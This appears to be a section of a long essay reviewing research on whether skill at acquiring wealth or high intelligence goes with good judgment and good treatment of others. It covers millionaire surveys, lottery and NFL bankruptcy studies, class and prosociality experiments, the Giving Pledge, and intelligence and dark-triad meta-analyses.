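Donnelly and colleagues used two surveys of millionaires. One asked 2,129 people worth at least $1.5 million to rate their satisfaction with their lives from 1 to 7. The other asked 2,026 people worth at least $1 million to rate their happiness from 1 to 10. The table compares each wealthier group with the least wealthy group in the same survey. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals typically vary.

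| Survey | Net worth | Difference from the least wealthy group |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | $3 million to $7.9 million | -0.02 |
| Life satisfaction | $8 million to $14.9 million | 0.15 |
| Life satisfaction | $15 million or more | 0.10 |
| Happiness | $2 million to $4.9 million | 0.02 |
| Happiness | $5 million to $9.9 million | -0.06 |
| Happiness | $10 million or more | 0.16 |

Only the differences of 0.15 and 0.16 were statistically significant, and both are tiny. With a difference of 0.16, a random person from the richer group would be happier than a random person from the other group only about 54 or 55 times in 100.

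The millionaires expected much more than this from extra money. The second survey asked everyone who had not rated their happiness at the top of the scale how much more wealth would raise it by one point. Over a third said no increase would, which could mean either that they had enough or that no realistic sum would help. But 22 per cent said they would need to double their wealth, and 18 per cent said a 50 per cent increase would be enough. The most common answer for reaching a perfect 10 was ten times their current wealth. The pattern of answers was the same at every level of wealth, so people with $10 million gave much the same multiples as people with $1 million, who might have expected $10 million to be enough.

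Those hopes look too high. The richest group had at least five times as much money as the least wealthy, yet the averages for all four groups lay between 7.72 and 8.03. That is a difference of less than a third of a point, while many respondents expected a whole point from doubling their wealth. Doubling one's own wealth may bring a larger gain than these comparisons between people suggest, but the gain would have to be much larger to match what those respondents expected. People who overestimate what the next million will do for them have a reason to keep earning past the point where it helps, as Hsee's participants did with chocolates.

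Comparing earned with inherited money is more useful for testing whether skill at gaining money goes with good judgment about using it for oneself. If it does, people who earned their wealth should tend to be happier than equally wealthy people who inherited it. Donnelly and colleagues found that they were happier in both surveys after allowing for total wealth, but only by about 0.1 standard deviations.

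Some of that difference may not come from judgment. People may value money more because they worked for it, and earners may differ from heirs in other ways, such as conscientiousness. The measure was also crude and could have hidden a larger difference. It counted how many of a person's sources of wealth were unearned, so someone who named a small legacy and a large business would score as half unearned. Still, if earning a fortune took the same ability as living well on one, we would expect a much bigger gap between earners and heirs.

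Wealthy people seem to use their time a little differently. *Time Use and Happiness of Millionaires* (Smeets, Whillans and colleagues, 2019) reports two studies in the Netherlands, one comparing 863 affluent people with 1,232 members of the general population and the other comparing 690 with 306. The affluent worked as much as everyone else. According to Pulse Kenya, leisure took up about 46 per cent of both groups' time. Millionaires spent 22 per cent of their time on active leisure such as exercise, hobbies and volunteering, against 15.7 per cent for the general population, and less on resting and watching television. The difference is about one hour in a sixteen-hour waking day.

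Smeets and colleagues link active leisure to greater satisfaction with life, so the time millionaires spend on it is some evidence of good judgment. But exercise and volunteering cost little, and energetic people may be more likely both to get rich and to go running. The millionaires could also have afforded to work less but did not. Some may be overearning. Others probably like their jobs, since the millionaires spent more of their working time on tasks they had control over.

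### Money that comes suddenly

Researchers study lottery winners because chance decides who gets the money, so winners and losers should otherwise be alike. Donnelly and colleagues describe two older studies of how winners felt, from 1978 and 2007. The 1978 study found that 22 people who had won about $480,000 on average were no happier than their neighbours and took less pleasure in ordinary activities. With so few winners, it could have detected only a large difference. The 2007 study followed 137 people who had won about $200,000 on average. They were under more mental stress in the year of the win, but two years later their psychological well-being had improved slightly.

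More has been written about lottery winners who lose everything. Fortune (2016) repeats a claim by the Certified Financial Planner Board of Standards, an American professional body, that nearly a third of lottery winners declare bankruptcy. That figure doesn't show how many would have gone bankrupt anyway. *The Ticket to Easy Street*, by Hankins, Hoekstra and Paige Skiba, addresses this by comparing people who won $50,000 to $150,000 in the Florida lottery with people who won small prizes. There were many bankruptcies to study. Vanderbilt University's *Lotteries from big bucks to bankruptcy* (2009) reports that almost 2,000 winners of one Florida game went bankrupt within five years.

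The large prizes postponed bankruptcy but did not prevent it. Large winners who later filed had about the same net assets and unsecured debt as small winners who filed, so they had apparently spent the money without improving their finances. This is good evidence that a windfall often fails to rescue people in financial trouble, but it doesn't show that winning ruins people, because the small winners went bankrupt too.

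People who spend a windfall have not necessarily wasted it. According to Fortune (2022), Guido Imbens, Donald Rubin and Bruce Sacerdote found that lottery winners had saved only 16 cents of each dollar about ten years later. The same article reports that people in their twenties, thirties and forties who received a large gift or inheritance quickly lost half of it through spending or bad investments. An heir who spent half his inheritance on a long illness in the family would look the same in these figures as one who put half into a friend's failed nightclub.

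Neither group needed any skill to get the money. Their troubles show that money does not give people good judgment, as most people would expect.

American football players are a better case, because they are paid for a rare skill. Carlson, Kim and colleagues, in *Bankruptcy Rates among NFL Players with Short-Lived Income Spikes* (2015), followed the players drafted by National Football League (NFL) teams between 1996 and 2003, who numbered about 2,000 according to Fox Sports. A player with a career of median length earned about $3.2 million in a few years. Spread over fifty years, that is $64,000 a year before tax and without interest. Economists' standard model predicts that players would save much of it for the decades after they stop playing. But 15.7 per cent had filed for bankruptcy within twelve years of retiring, according to *16% of retired NFL players go bankrupt, a report says*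 (Roberts, 2015).

Players began filing for bankruptcy very soon after they retired, and neither a longer career nor higher total earnings made bankruptcy less likely. If players went bankrupt only because of ordinary bad luck, such as an unexpected bill, someone who had earned $10 million should have been much less likely to go bankrupt than someone who had earned $1 million. It looks as though the better-paid players' spending, investments or promises to other people grew along with their pay. But Carlson says in Caltech's *More Money, Same Bankruptcy Risk* that the results don't explain why players go bankrupt so often.

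The football study separates skill at earning money from skill at keeping it, but only for a narrow kind of earning. Playing football doesn't teach anyone to manage money, and a self-made investor might keep it much better. The study also doesn't measure how well players used their money. A player who went bankrupt after buying houses for all his relatives may have spent his money on what he cared about most. The comparison of self-made millionaires with heirs is more relevant to the difference between earning money and using it well, although it measures success with a single question about happiness.

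### Whether bad spending explains the small effect

In 2011 the psychologists Elizabeth Dunn, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson argued that when money doesn't make people happy, it is usually because they spend it badly. If they are right, the weak link between income and happiness is a sign that people judge poorly how to use their money.

There is good evidence that people's happiness depends partly on what they buy. A field experiment in *Buying time promotes happiness* (2017) found that working adults were happier after spending money to save time than after buying a material object. Other research has found similar advantages for spending on experiences and on other people. So some people could be happier on the same income if they spent it differently.

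It is much less clear that bad spending is the main reason more money adds so little, because diminishing returns would produce the same pattern even if nobody ever made a mistake. Suppose a perfectly wise spender gains one unit of happiness each time her income doubles. Going from $50,000 to $100,000 brings her one unit for an extra $50,000, but the next unit costs $100,000, so each extra dollar adds half as much happiness on average. Money can also do little about some troubles, however well it is spent. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest heartbreak, bereavement and clinical depression as possible reasons why the least happy people stop getting happier with more income at about $100,000.

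The happiest people may offer better support for Dunn and her co-authors, since this group's happiness rises faster at high incomes, perhaps because they know what to do with money. But the data do not follow individuals as they get richer, so the happiest people at $300,000 may have differed from those at $100,000 long before any of them earned that much. Later evidence has also weakened the premise of the claim, because average happiness does keep rising with income, though slowly.

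If good ends are those that are good for the agent, the gap between skill and use seems modest for most wealthy people. The millionaires in Donnelly's surveys rated their lives at nearly 6 out of 7 and nearly 8 out of 10. Their typical mistake is probably to expect too much from further gains. Disasters are less common but not rare, and about one football player in six suffered one. Nobody has measured how much better off the rich would be if they used their money as well as possible, so the typical loss could be larger than these surveys suggest. To estimate it, researchers would have to randomly assign some wealthy people to spend differently and follow them for years. They would also need a way to count ends other than happiness, since a woman who spends her fortune and her peace of mind on building an observatory may think it was well worth it.

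## How wealthy people treat others

A rich man who is satisfied with his life may treat other people well or badly. Since about 2010, psychologists and economists have argued over whether the rich are more selfish than other people. They have measured generosity, willingness to pursue one's own interest at other people's expense, and views about fairness, which need not go together. Someone can give generously to hospitals, cheat on his taxes and believe that the state should do little for the poor, and he might hold that belief even if it cost him money.

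Most of this research compares social classes, usually defined by income, education and occupation or by where people think they rank in society. The upper class in these studies therefore includes many comfortable graduates who never made a fortune, so the results are only loosely relevant to people who are especially good at gaining resources.

### Drivers, sweets and dice

*Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (Piff, Stancato and colleagues, 2012) made the claim that the rich behave worse widely known. It reported seven studies, two of them on California roads, where observers graded cars from 1 to 5 by make, age and appearance. At a four-way junction, 12.4 per cent of 274 drivers cut in ahead of someone whose turn it was. At a crossing, 34.9 per cent of 152 drivers failed to stop for a waiting pedestrian. Drivers of higher-status cars were more likely to cut in and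 more likely to fail to stop.

In a laboratory study, Piff and colleagues made people feel relatively low or high in rank by asking them to compare themselves with those at the very top or the very bottom of society. The experimenter later offered them sweets from a jar supposedly meant for children nearby. Those made to feel high in rank took 1.17 sweets on average, and the others took 0.60. In another study, participants reported their total from five rolls of a computerised die, believing that a higher total improved their chance of a cash prize. The rolls always added up to 12, so anyone who reported more was lying. People who placed themselves higher in society tended to overstate their totals more.

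Piff and colleagues suggested that upper-class people behave this way partly because they view greed more favorably. They asked some participants to list three benefits of greed before saying how likely they would be to steal or take bribes at work. Lower-class participants who did this exercise answered much like upper-class participants.

All seven studies came out as predicted, but several results were only just statistically significant. With samples this small, we would expect a few studies to fail by chance even if the theory were true. The psychologist Gregory Francis argued the same year that publication bias had contaminated the findings. The crossing study also included only five cars of the lowest status.

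Larger studies have not found the same pattern on the road. In *Social Status and Unethical Behavior*, Jung and colleagues (2023) repeated both driving studies with plans registered in advance, and found no evidence that drivers of higher-status cars behaved worse. In *The relationship between social class and unethical and prosocial (traffic) behavior*, Greitemeyer (2023) recorded 374 drivers at a marked crossing in a small Austrian city. About 19 per cent failed to stop, and the status of the car made no significant difference. It also made no significant difference at an unmarked crossing in Innsbruck, where stopping was only a courtesy and about 48 per cent of 365 drivers stopped.

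The greed experiment has not held up well either. FORRT's *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two failed attempts to repeat work from the 2012 paper and one with mixed results. The study with mixed results repeated the greed experiment four times. Its data, combined with the original data, showed that greed did not change how social status was related to unethical behaviour. In a *Corrigendum* (2017), Balakrishnan, Palma and colleagues corrected part of this study because they had entered social status the wrong way round when estimating its direct effect.

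The evidence is mixed. Greitemeyer lists three later studies that did find worse behaviour among upper-class people. He also describes a 2015 paper by Dubois and colleagues, which found that upper-class people were more willing to behave unethically to benefit themselves, while lower-class people were more willing to do so to benefit someone else. If that is right, the classes may differ more in whom they are willing to be dishonest for than in how honest they are overall.

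### The misdelivered envelopes

Cars are a poor measure of wealth, and a rich driver can pay a fine more easily than a poor one. In *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021) used a task equally open to everyone. They picked 180 rich and 180 poor households in a Dutch city by the value or rent of their homes. The rich households had about €2.5 million on average and the poor ones about €27,000.

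A researcher dressed as a postal worker put an envelope addressed to somebody else in each household's letterbox. Through the thin paper, people could read a card to "Joost" from his grandfather and see that it came with €5 or €20. Some envelopes contained a banknote and others a bank-transfer card that only Joost could use. Keeping a transfer card saved a household only the few minutes it would have taken to post it back.

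| Contents | Returned by rich households | Returned by poor households |
|---|---|---|
| Bank-transfer card | 86% | 48% |
| Banknote | 77% | 28% |
| All envelopes | 81% | 38% |

Rich households returned more than twice as many envelopes overall as poor households. Andreoni and colleagues checked several mundane explanations for the gap. They posted 85 envelopes to Joost from the same neighbourhoods, and all but one arrived intact, so postal workers weren't stealing them. In a survey, 89 per cent of social-housing tenants knew they could drop a misdelivered letter in a postbox. Describing Joost as poor, and his grandfather as barely able to afford the gift, did not significantly change how many envelopes poor households returned.

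Poor households may have had less attention to spare for Joost's letter. An earlier version of the paper, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop's *Are the rich more selfish than the poor* (2017), examined this by comparing return rates in the weeks after the usual Dutch payday. Its estimates imply that the share of cards poor households returned fell from about 66 per cent in the week of payday to 17 per cent three weeks later. Rich households showed no clear change.

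The 2017 paper then estimated what each group would do under no financial pressure. It assumed that poor households feel some pressure even in the week they are paid, equal to what one more week of waiting would add. Removing this pressure raises their estimated return rate from 66 to about 80 per cent. The same calculation lowers the rate for the rich from 82 to 78 per cent. The paper concluded that rich and poor were equally altruistic and that the poor simply had less money.

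This assumption is reasonable, but the conclusion depends heavily on it, because the rich were still ahead in payday week itself. The estimate is also imprecise. If the true figure for the poor is 80 per cent, the data would fit a figure for the rich anywhere from about 51 to 94 per cent. The version published in 2021 reached a different conclusion from the same experiment by estimating the effect of payday across cards and cash together. It found that the rich were still 31 percentage points more likely to return a card. Neither analysis suggests that the rich are more selfish, but it remains uncertain whether they are less selfish or would behave just like the poor if they had as little money.

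Returning a letter may also have little to do with generosity. Households were about as likely to return €20 as €5, which suggests they gave little thought to how much Joost would lose. Some probably just thought people should pass on misdelivered post. The Netherlands is also one of the world's least corrupt countries, so rich people elsewhere might behave differently.

### Larger samples

Surveys cover more people and more kinds of help. Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle (2015) analysed eight large representative samples in *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class* and mostly found that higher-class people were more likely to volunteer and give to charity, and gave a larger percentage of their income. Piff's group had cited American data that seemed to show the opposite.

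Part of the disagreement is about whether to count people who give nothing. According to figures in Andreoni and colleagues' 2017 paper, 30 per cent of American households with incomes under $15,000 gave to charity, compared with 91 per cent of those with more than $200,000. Among the households that gave, the poorer ones gave 3.6 per cent of their income and the richer ones 1.8 per cent. But if we include the households that gave nothing, the average is roughly 1.1 per cent for the poorer group and 1.6 per cent for the richer one.

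The largest review of the subject, *Social class and prosociality* (Wu and colleagues, 2025), combined 471 studies of more than two million people. Higher-class people were slightly more inclined to help others, with a correlation of 0.065. Of two people picked at random, the one of higher class would be more helpful about 52 times in 100, which is far too weak a link to predict how a particular rich person treats others.

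In *People from Higher Social Classes are Slightly More Prosocial* (2025), Wu and colleagues found an even weaker correlation, 0.016, when nobody was watching. They suggest that upper-class people may care a little more about the reputation they gain from public generosity, though few studies have tested this. The envelope experiment is evidence against this explanation, because the gap was large even though people returned the letters in private. But it compared households whose wealth differed about ninetyfold, and some of the poor ones were running out of money, so we would expect a bigger gap than in a typical survey.

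The link between class and helping also depends on the type of help. Stark, Tröster and Van Quaquebeke, in *Integrating the sociocultural and economic effects of social class on prosocial behavior*, reanalysed part of the same data. The correlation between class and helping was 0.12 when helping cost money and the helper never met the person in need, but about 0.02 when the two dealt with each other directly. Stark and colleagues think that working-class people feel more obliged to help someone in front of them, while a shortage of money limits what they can do for strangers. In an experiment with 7,722 people in four countries, described in PsyPost's *People with higher socioeconomic status are more charitable with their money*, people of higher status gave away more money but spent less time on a tedious task to benefit someone else. Studies that measure only donations probably overstate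 how generous higher-status people are, because money is what they can most easily spare.

Andreoni and colleagues summarise a survey of the Dutch population by Trautmann and colleagues, which found that wealthier people were more likely to volunteer and trust others, but also more likely to cheat on their taxes and their spouses. They were no more likely to lie, steal or take bribes. Rich people have more tax to avoid and more ways of avoiding it, so their cheating may reflect opportunity more than character. The survey also relied on people to admit what they had done.

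### Millionaires, law students and the self-made

Very few of these studies include many millionaires. Paul Smeets, Rob Bauer and Uri Gneezy recruited some through a bank for experiments they published in 2015. According to *High-status individuals are held to higher ethical standards*, each millionaire had more than €1 million in liquid wealth and received €100 to divide with another person. Some recipients were also millionaires, and others earned less than €12,500 a year.

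In one version, called an ultimatum game, the recipient could reject the offer and leave both people with nothing. The millionaires offered low-income recipients 63.9 per cent of the money on average. They gave even more in a dictator game, where the recipient had to accept any amount, so fear of rejection can't explain their generosity. They also gave more to poor recipients than to other millionaires, and more than people had typically given in earlier studies.

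This is good evidence that millionaires will give a poor person a modest sum when given the chance. But €64 is less than 0.01% of €1 million, so giving it cost them almost nothing. They also knew that researchers working with their bank were watching. We can't tell from this whether they would give away a tenth of their fortune.

In a study published in 2015, the economist Raymond Fisman and his colleagues examined how people trade equality against efficiency, meaning the total amount that everyone receives. Participants divided money with a stranger many times, while the researchers varied how much the stranger gained from each dollar the participant gave up. For example, giving up a dollar might provide the stranger with three dollars in one round and only 30 cents in another. A person who cares mainly about efficiency gives freely in the first case and very little in the second. Someone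 who cares mainly about equality gives up more money in the second case, because it takes more to keep the two shares level.

Fisman and his colleagues used a game to compare students at Yale Law School, many of whom will hold powerful positions, with a broad sample of Americans. The students put more weight on their own payoff, and much more on efficiency when it conflicted with equality. Students who leaned towards equality were more likely to take jobs at non-profit organisations later, so the game seems to have measured something real about them.

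Caring about efficiency is not selfish. A student who gives up $10 so that a stranger gets $30 is being generous, and someone who prefers the larger total may have good moral reasons. Only the greater weight that the students put on their own payoff supports the charge against elites, and that finding comes from a group selected for academic success, most of whom were not yet rich.

To study views of fairness apart from self-interest, Alain Cohn and colleagues asked Americans, both in the top 5 per cent and in the rest of the population, to divide money between two strangers. The wealthy accepted more inequality between the strangers. The difference came mainly from people who had become wealthy during their lives, not from those born rich.

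Self-made people may have learned from their own success that effort is rewarded, and underestimated how much luck helped them. Or people who already thought this way may have worked harder to get rich. Either way, we can't count their view as a morally bad end without settling how much inequality is fair, and thoughtful people disagree about that. The result shows that someone can oppose redistribution for reasons beyond protecting his own money.

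### The Giving Pledge

The Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched in 2010, involves far larger sums than laboratory games do. Billionaires who sign it make a public but unenforceable promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity during their lives or in their wills.

The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning American research group that campaigns against concentrated wealth, reviewed the pledge's record in 2025. Of the 57 Americans who signed in the first year, 32 were still billionaires, and their combined wealth had risen by 166 per cent after inflation. The institute judged that John and Laura Arnold were the only living couple among the original signers who had already given away enough to keep the promise. It judged that eight of the 22 American signers who had died had kept theirs.

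The Giving Pledge replied that the review was misleading and left out important kinds of giving. Living signers also still have time to fulfill the pledge, because it lets them leave the money in their wills. And a growing fortune doesn't show that its owner gives little. For example, a woman might sign with $10 billion, earn another $30 billion from her investments, and give away $10 billion over the same years. She would have given away as much as she owned when she signed, but she would be three times as rich as she was then and have given away only a quarter of the $40 billion she had in total.

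The record of those who have died is harder to excuse, since they can't give any more themselves. But some of their estates may still be paying out, and with only 22 people, a few disputed cases would change the overall result.

The institute also estimated that about 80 per cent of the original signers' giving had gone to private foundations, which the donors often control. American law requires such foundations to spend only about 5 per cent of their assets each year, so a gift can count towards the pledge long before it helps anyone. A donor could justify the delay if the foundation's investments grow faster than the problems it hopes to solve, but a foundation also suits donors who don't know what to do with the money.

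These figures measure how much the signers gave away and how soon, but not whether the money did much good.

### Why donors choose less effective charities

In the R × v model, a donor who gives $1 million to a charity with a v of 100 does as much good as one who gives $100 million to a charity with a v of 1. Charities may really differ this much. In a 2020 paper, Lucius Caviola and colleagues asked experts to compare charities that help the global poor. The experts estimated that the most effective ones do about 100 times as much good per dollar as the average one. Members of the public thought the ratio was about 1.5.

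People who believe that the best charity is only 50% better than the average have little reason to spend weeks looking for it. Caviola and colleagues found that people who were told how large the difference actually is gave more to the most effective charity and less to an average one. So some ineffective giving is a mistake that better information can correct.

Telling people how effective charities are does not always stop them from choosing less effective ones. Jonathan Berman and colleagues (2018) gave participants easy-to-compare information about the effectiveness of various charities, but participants still often picked a less effective charity because they preferred its cause. They relied much more on such figures when they chose a financial investment or imagined allocating aid on behalf of an organisation. So they could understand and use the numbers, but many evidently regarded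 a personal donation as a matter of taste.

A woman who gives to research on the disease that killed her father need not be confused, because she may want to honour him, and another charity would not do that however many lives it saved. On Hume's account, her preference contains no mistake that facts could correct. We could still say that her gift does less for everyone affected than it might have done. If she believes she has done the most good she could, she is mistaken.

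These experiments tested ordinary people (students and online participants), so they are evidence about donors in general. Rich donors can pay for expert advice, and those who give through a foundation may think more like the participants who allocated aid for an organisation. But rich donors also have more flatterers and less reason to listen to critics. It is hard to say which of these differences matters more without studies of rich donors. Even if they are no worse than others at choosing charities, their poor choices waste far more money.

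### Household spending and obedient AI

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, predicts how people will use advanced AI from how they spend money now. Many researchers call an AI system "aligned" if it tries to do what its user wants. To a first approximation, Barnett thinks, aligned systems would make people far richer. He argues that these systems would mostly serve private consumption, because that is what people mostly want. In data from 2019, American households spent only about 3.1 per cent of their total spending on voluntary gifts and charity. Most of the rest went on things like housing and cars for themselves, their family or their friends.

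Barnett adds that people today are many times richer than their ancestors but have not become saints. He also expects the market to discourage more benevolent AI systems, because someone who hires a worker wants the job done and is unlikely to choose one who would work for all humanity instead. Laws and social norms would still limit what AI systems did for their owners, but obeying them would not make the systems benevolent, since selfish people also obey the law.

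Barnett does not think that private consumption is bad in itself. If everyone is rich and spends money on themselves, the result could be as good as if they all spent it on each other. He worries about those who are harmed by other people's consumption and don't share in it. Many people say they dislike animal suffering, yet most go on eating meat. Barnett thinks something similar could happen with AI systems if those able to suffer turned out to be more productive or cheaper to train.

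Some of Barnett's critics reply that a typical household is a poor guide to the very rich, since a fair number of them have committed large shares of their fortunes to charity. Barnett answers that, by Forbes's count in 2023, the 400 richest Americans had given away more than $250 billion, which was less than 6 per cent of their combined net worth. Many have promised to give most of their money when they die, but he regards this as weak evidence of altruism, because the dead have no selfish use for it. That seems too dismissive, since these donors could leave it all to their children instead. Still, the Forbes figure is only about twice the household share, although these people are thousands of times richer. The comparison is rough, because the household figure is a share of a year's spending and the Forbes figure is a share of wealth.

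A different reply is that selfish wants may run out. Someone who owned ten thousand stars might struggle to find a personal use for more than two or three, while someone who wanted to help as many beings as possible could use them all. On this view, moral aims would eventually direct most of the spending, even if few people cared about them strongly. Barnett doubts that selfish wants run out, because rising incomes have not obviously led people to give away a larger share. But the increase in wealth his critics have in mind is vastly greater than any in history, so past spending is weak evidence about its effects. Still, wealthy people could find new private uses for their wealth, such as extending their own lives.

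Whether people's wealth does good overall depends on the harm done by their private spending as well as the share they give away. Suppose a household spends 3 units on others with a v of 5 and 97 units on itself, and count only the effects on outsiders. If its private spending has a v of -0.1, outsiders gain 15 units and lose 9.7, so they are better off overall. If that v is -0.2, they lose 19.4 and are worse off. The harm from private consumption may therefore matter more than whether people give away 3 per cent or 6, and household budgets do not measure that harm.

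## Whether cleverer people have better character

Many wealthy people are not exceptionally clever, so their behaviour is only indirect evidence about how skill relates to people's ends. Psychologists and economists have also directly compared intelligence test scores with how people treat others. These tests measure only part of instrumental competence, but the results are evidence about the no-correlation reading of the orthogonality thesis. If that reading is true of people, clever people should have good ends about as often as everyone else.

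Better behaviour among clever people would not be enough to show that they have better character. One shopkeeper might give correct change because she likes her customers, and another because she wants them to come back. Both treat regular customers the same way, but the second has no such reason to be honest with a tourist who will never return. Clever people might likewise treat others better because they care more about them, or only because they see further ahead in their own interest.

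### Cooperation in repeated games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, used a version in which both players earned 48 points if they both cooperated and 25 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other player 12. In a single round, a player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

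Students at the University of Warwick took a reasoning test and came back two days later to play a repeated game with people who had similar scores. They did not know how the researchers had grouped them. After each round, there was a 75 per cent chance that the same pair would play another, and when a game ended everyone got a new partner. The higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups cooperated at similar rates at first. Over the session, cooperation rose to between 80 and 90 per cent in the higher-scoring group and stayed at about 40 per cent in the lower-scoring group.

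Cooperation was in the players' own interest. After each round, a pair could expect to play three more. A player who defected against a cooperative partner gained 2 points immediately, but if both then defected for the rest of the game, he lost 23 points a round, or about 69 in total. Lower-scoring players were more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated. Proto and colleagues compare this to "goal neglect", in which someone can state a rule but fails to apply it.

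Other results suggest that the groups differed mainly in foresight. They were equally cooperative in the first round, before anyone had learned how the others played. When the researchers asked afterwards, both groups were about equally likely to say they had cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice. They also kept to agreements equally well in games where breaking one brought no immediate gain.

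Proto and colleagues then cut the chance of another round to 50 per cent. This made cooperation less valuable, and students in three of the four higher-scoring groups cooperated about as little as those in the lower-scoring groups. Foresight can't fully explain the drop, because cooperating would still have been worthwhile if both players could rely on each other. But if the higher-scoring students had cared much more about their partners than the lower-scoring students did, we would expect them to have kept cooperating more.

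One-shot games are a better test of concern for others, because the players don't expect to deal with each other again. Proto and colleagues describe a trust game from a 2009 study by Burks and colleagues. One player decided how much money to send to another, who then decided how much to send back. People with higher IQs sent more as first players, which might just have been a good bet on the other person's honesty. But as second players they also returned more to those who had sent them a lot, which is some evidence of better ends because they had nothing to gain from it. However, they returned less than others did to people who had sent little, so they may have cared more about repaying favours than about the other player's welfare.

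Intelligent players can also be worse partners. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, found that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. More intelligent players put less trust in less able partners. In one version of another game, where two people had to coordinate but preferred different outcomes, the more intelligent players tried to force their preferred outcome.

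### Intelligence and crime

On average, criminal offenders score lower than other people on intelligence tests. Michels (2022), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, pooled seven data sets covering 966 people, mostly prisoners and other offenders. Their average IQ was 93.4, compared with 100 for the general population. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a random member of the public would outscore a random member of this group about 63 times in 100. The data sets come from research on psychopathy, so the people in them may not be typical offenders.

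Prisoners are also only the offenders who were caught, and cleverer offenders may avoid being caught more often. Some harmful ways of getting rich are legal, so crime figures would not have included Crassus's offers to buy burning houses.

Even if clever people commit fewer crimes, they may not care more about the victims. Suppose two men are considering a robbery that would bring in $1,000, with a one in ten chance of a year in prison. One earns $60,000 a year, so the risk costs him $6,000 in expected wages. The other earns $5,000, so it costs him $500. If they care only about money, the robbery is worthwhile for the second man but not for the first. Intelligence can reduce crime by helping people get better jobs, without changing what they want.

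Research on psychopathy helps to distinguish concern for others from foresight. Psychopathy is a personality trait that combines a lack of remorse and empathy with manipulative and antisocial behaviour. Michels found that its impulsive, thrill-seeking and criminal side is associated with slightly lower intelligence, but the tendency to manipulate people with superficial charm appeared to be unrelated to intelligence. If intelligence made people more considerate, clever people should also be less manipulative. Instead, they seem to avoid mainly bad behaviour that is also likely to hurt them.

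### Psychopaths, narcissists and manipulators

Psychologists use the term "dark triad" for psychopathy, narcissism (a sense of superiority and entitlement) and Machiavellianism (a cold readiness to manipulate people for one's own purposes). These traits could plausibly go with either high or low intelligence. Clever people might find it easier to exploit others and get away with it, while less clever people might turn to manipulation because they can't succeed in more respectable ways.

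*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) tested both ideas by combining 48 samples totaling 10,313 people. The average correlations between intelligence and the three Dark Triad traits ranged from -0.05 to 0.03, and none was statistically significant. The samples came almost entirely from the United States and Canada, and the review left out prisoners and psychiatric patients, who might have shown a stronger link.

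Michels's larger meta-analysis included offenders and reached a similar result. The correlation with intelligence was 0.02 for both Machiavellianism and narcissism, and -0.075 for psychopathy. The psychopathy figure comes from more than 34,000 people, so it is unlikely to be chance, but it is tiny. Someone with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98 per cent of people, would on average be only 0.15 standard deviations less psychopathic than the typical person. If two people were picked at random, the cleverer would be more psychopathic about 48 times in 100.

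The true link with psychopathy could be stronger. Michels pooled seven data sets and found a correlation of -0.32, although it was only around -0.1 within most of the sets. Each set may have covered too narrow a range of people to show the full relationship. But pooling can also create a correlation, for example if the institutions with the most psychopathic residents also happened to have the least able residents. Michels considers the estimate from the full meta-analysis more credible.

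A few findings suggest larger links with other traits. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that runs online psychology studies, found that IQ correlated at -0.20 with narcissism and -0.24 with sadism among 701 people. The narcissism figure looks like an outlier, since Michels found almost no link among 2,634 people. The meta-analyses did not cover sadism, so that result may hold up.

Most studies of Machiavellianism and narcissism rely on questionnaires, and a clever manipulator may know which answers to avoid. This could make clever people look better than they are. Michels's psychopathy figure is less affected, because most of the studies behind it used a checklist that trained assessors complete.

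Evidence about ordinary kindness is similar. Many psychologists describe personality with five broad traits, one of which is agreeableness, or how kind, trusting and cooperative someone is. *Personality and intelligence*, a large meta-analysis, found that the two traits most strongly correlated with intelligence are openness to experience (0.20) and neuroticism (-0.09). The correlation with agreeableness must therefore be weaker than 0.09 in either direction.

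### Ethics professors and biased reasoners

Perhaps intelligence improves people's ends only when they use it to think about right and wrong, as ethics professors do for a living. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) compared 198 ethics professors with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They asked about eight matters, including voting, eating meat, donating blood, giving to charity, answering students' emails and staying in touch with one's mother. For some of these, they could also check what the professors had done.

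The ethicists expressed somewhat stricter moral views than the others, but on none of the eight matters did they behave significantly better than both comparison groups. Schwitzgebel's (2011) post announcing the results, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, added that ethicists were not consistently better than other professors at living up to their views. The relationship between views and behaviour was closer for ethicists than for other professors on voting, but weaker on charitable donation. It is striking that expertise in ethics did not help with donation, which is the closest of the eight matters to judgment about use.

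In *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013) regard their findings as challenging the idea that explicit reasoning has much power to change people's moral opinions and conduct. The challenge is real, but there are other explanations. People who worry about their own conduct may be more likely to study ethics, and they might have behaved worse if they hadn't. The eight matters are also fairly minor, and a professor who ignores emails might still risk her career to protect a student. Schwitzgebel and Rust had led every published quantitative study on the subject when they summarised the research in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, so independent results would be valuable.

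The three groups of professors are probably about equally intelligent, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether cleverness itself improves behaviour. It provides better evidence about moral reflection among people who are already clever.

Cleverness also does little to make people judge claims fairly when they have a stake in them. In 2007, the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West published experiments in which more than 1,400 university students rated claims relevant to their own habits or beliefs. Smokers, for example, were less willing than non-smokers to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful. Stanovich and West found very little evidence that students with greater cognitive ability were less biased in this way, though a difference might have appeared in a more varied group than university students.

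This kind of bias matters because it lets people with decent ends do harm. A smoker may want to avoid hurting his children but believe too readily that his smoke is safe. On Hume's account, reason can correct that belief, and an intelligent person should be better able to find the evidence against it. But he is also better able to find flaws in that evidence if he wants it to be wrong.

### Measuring wisdom

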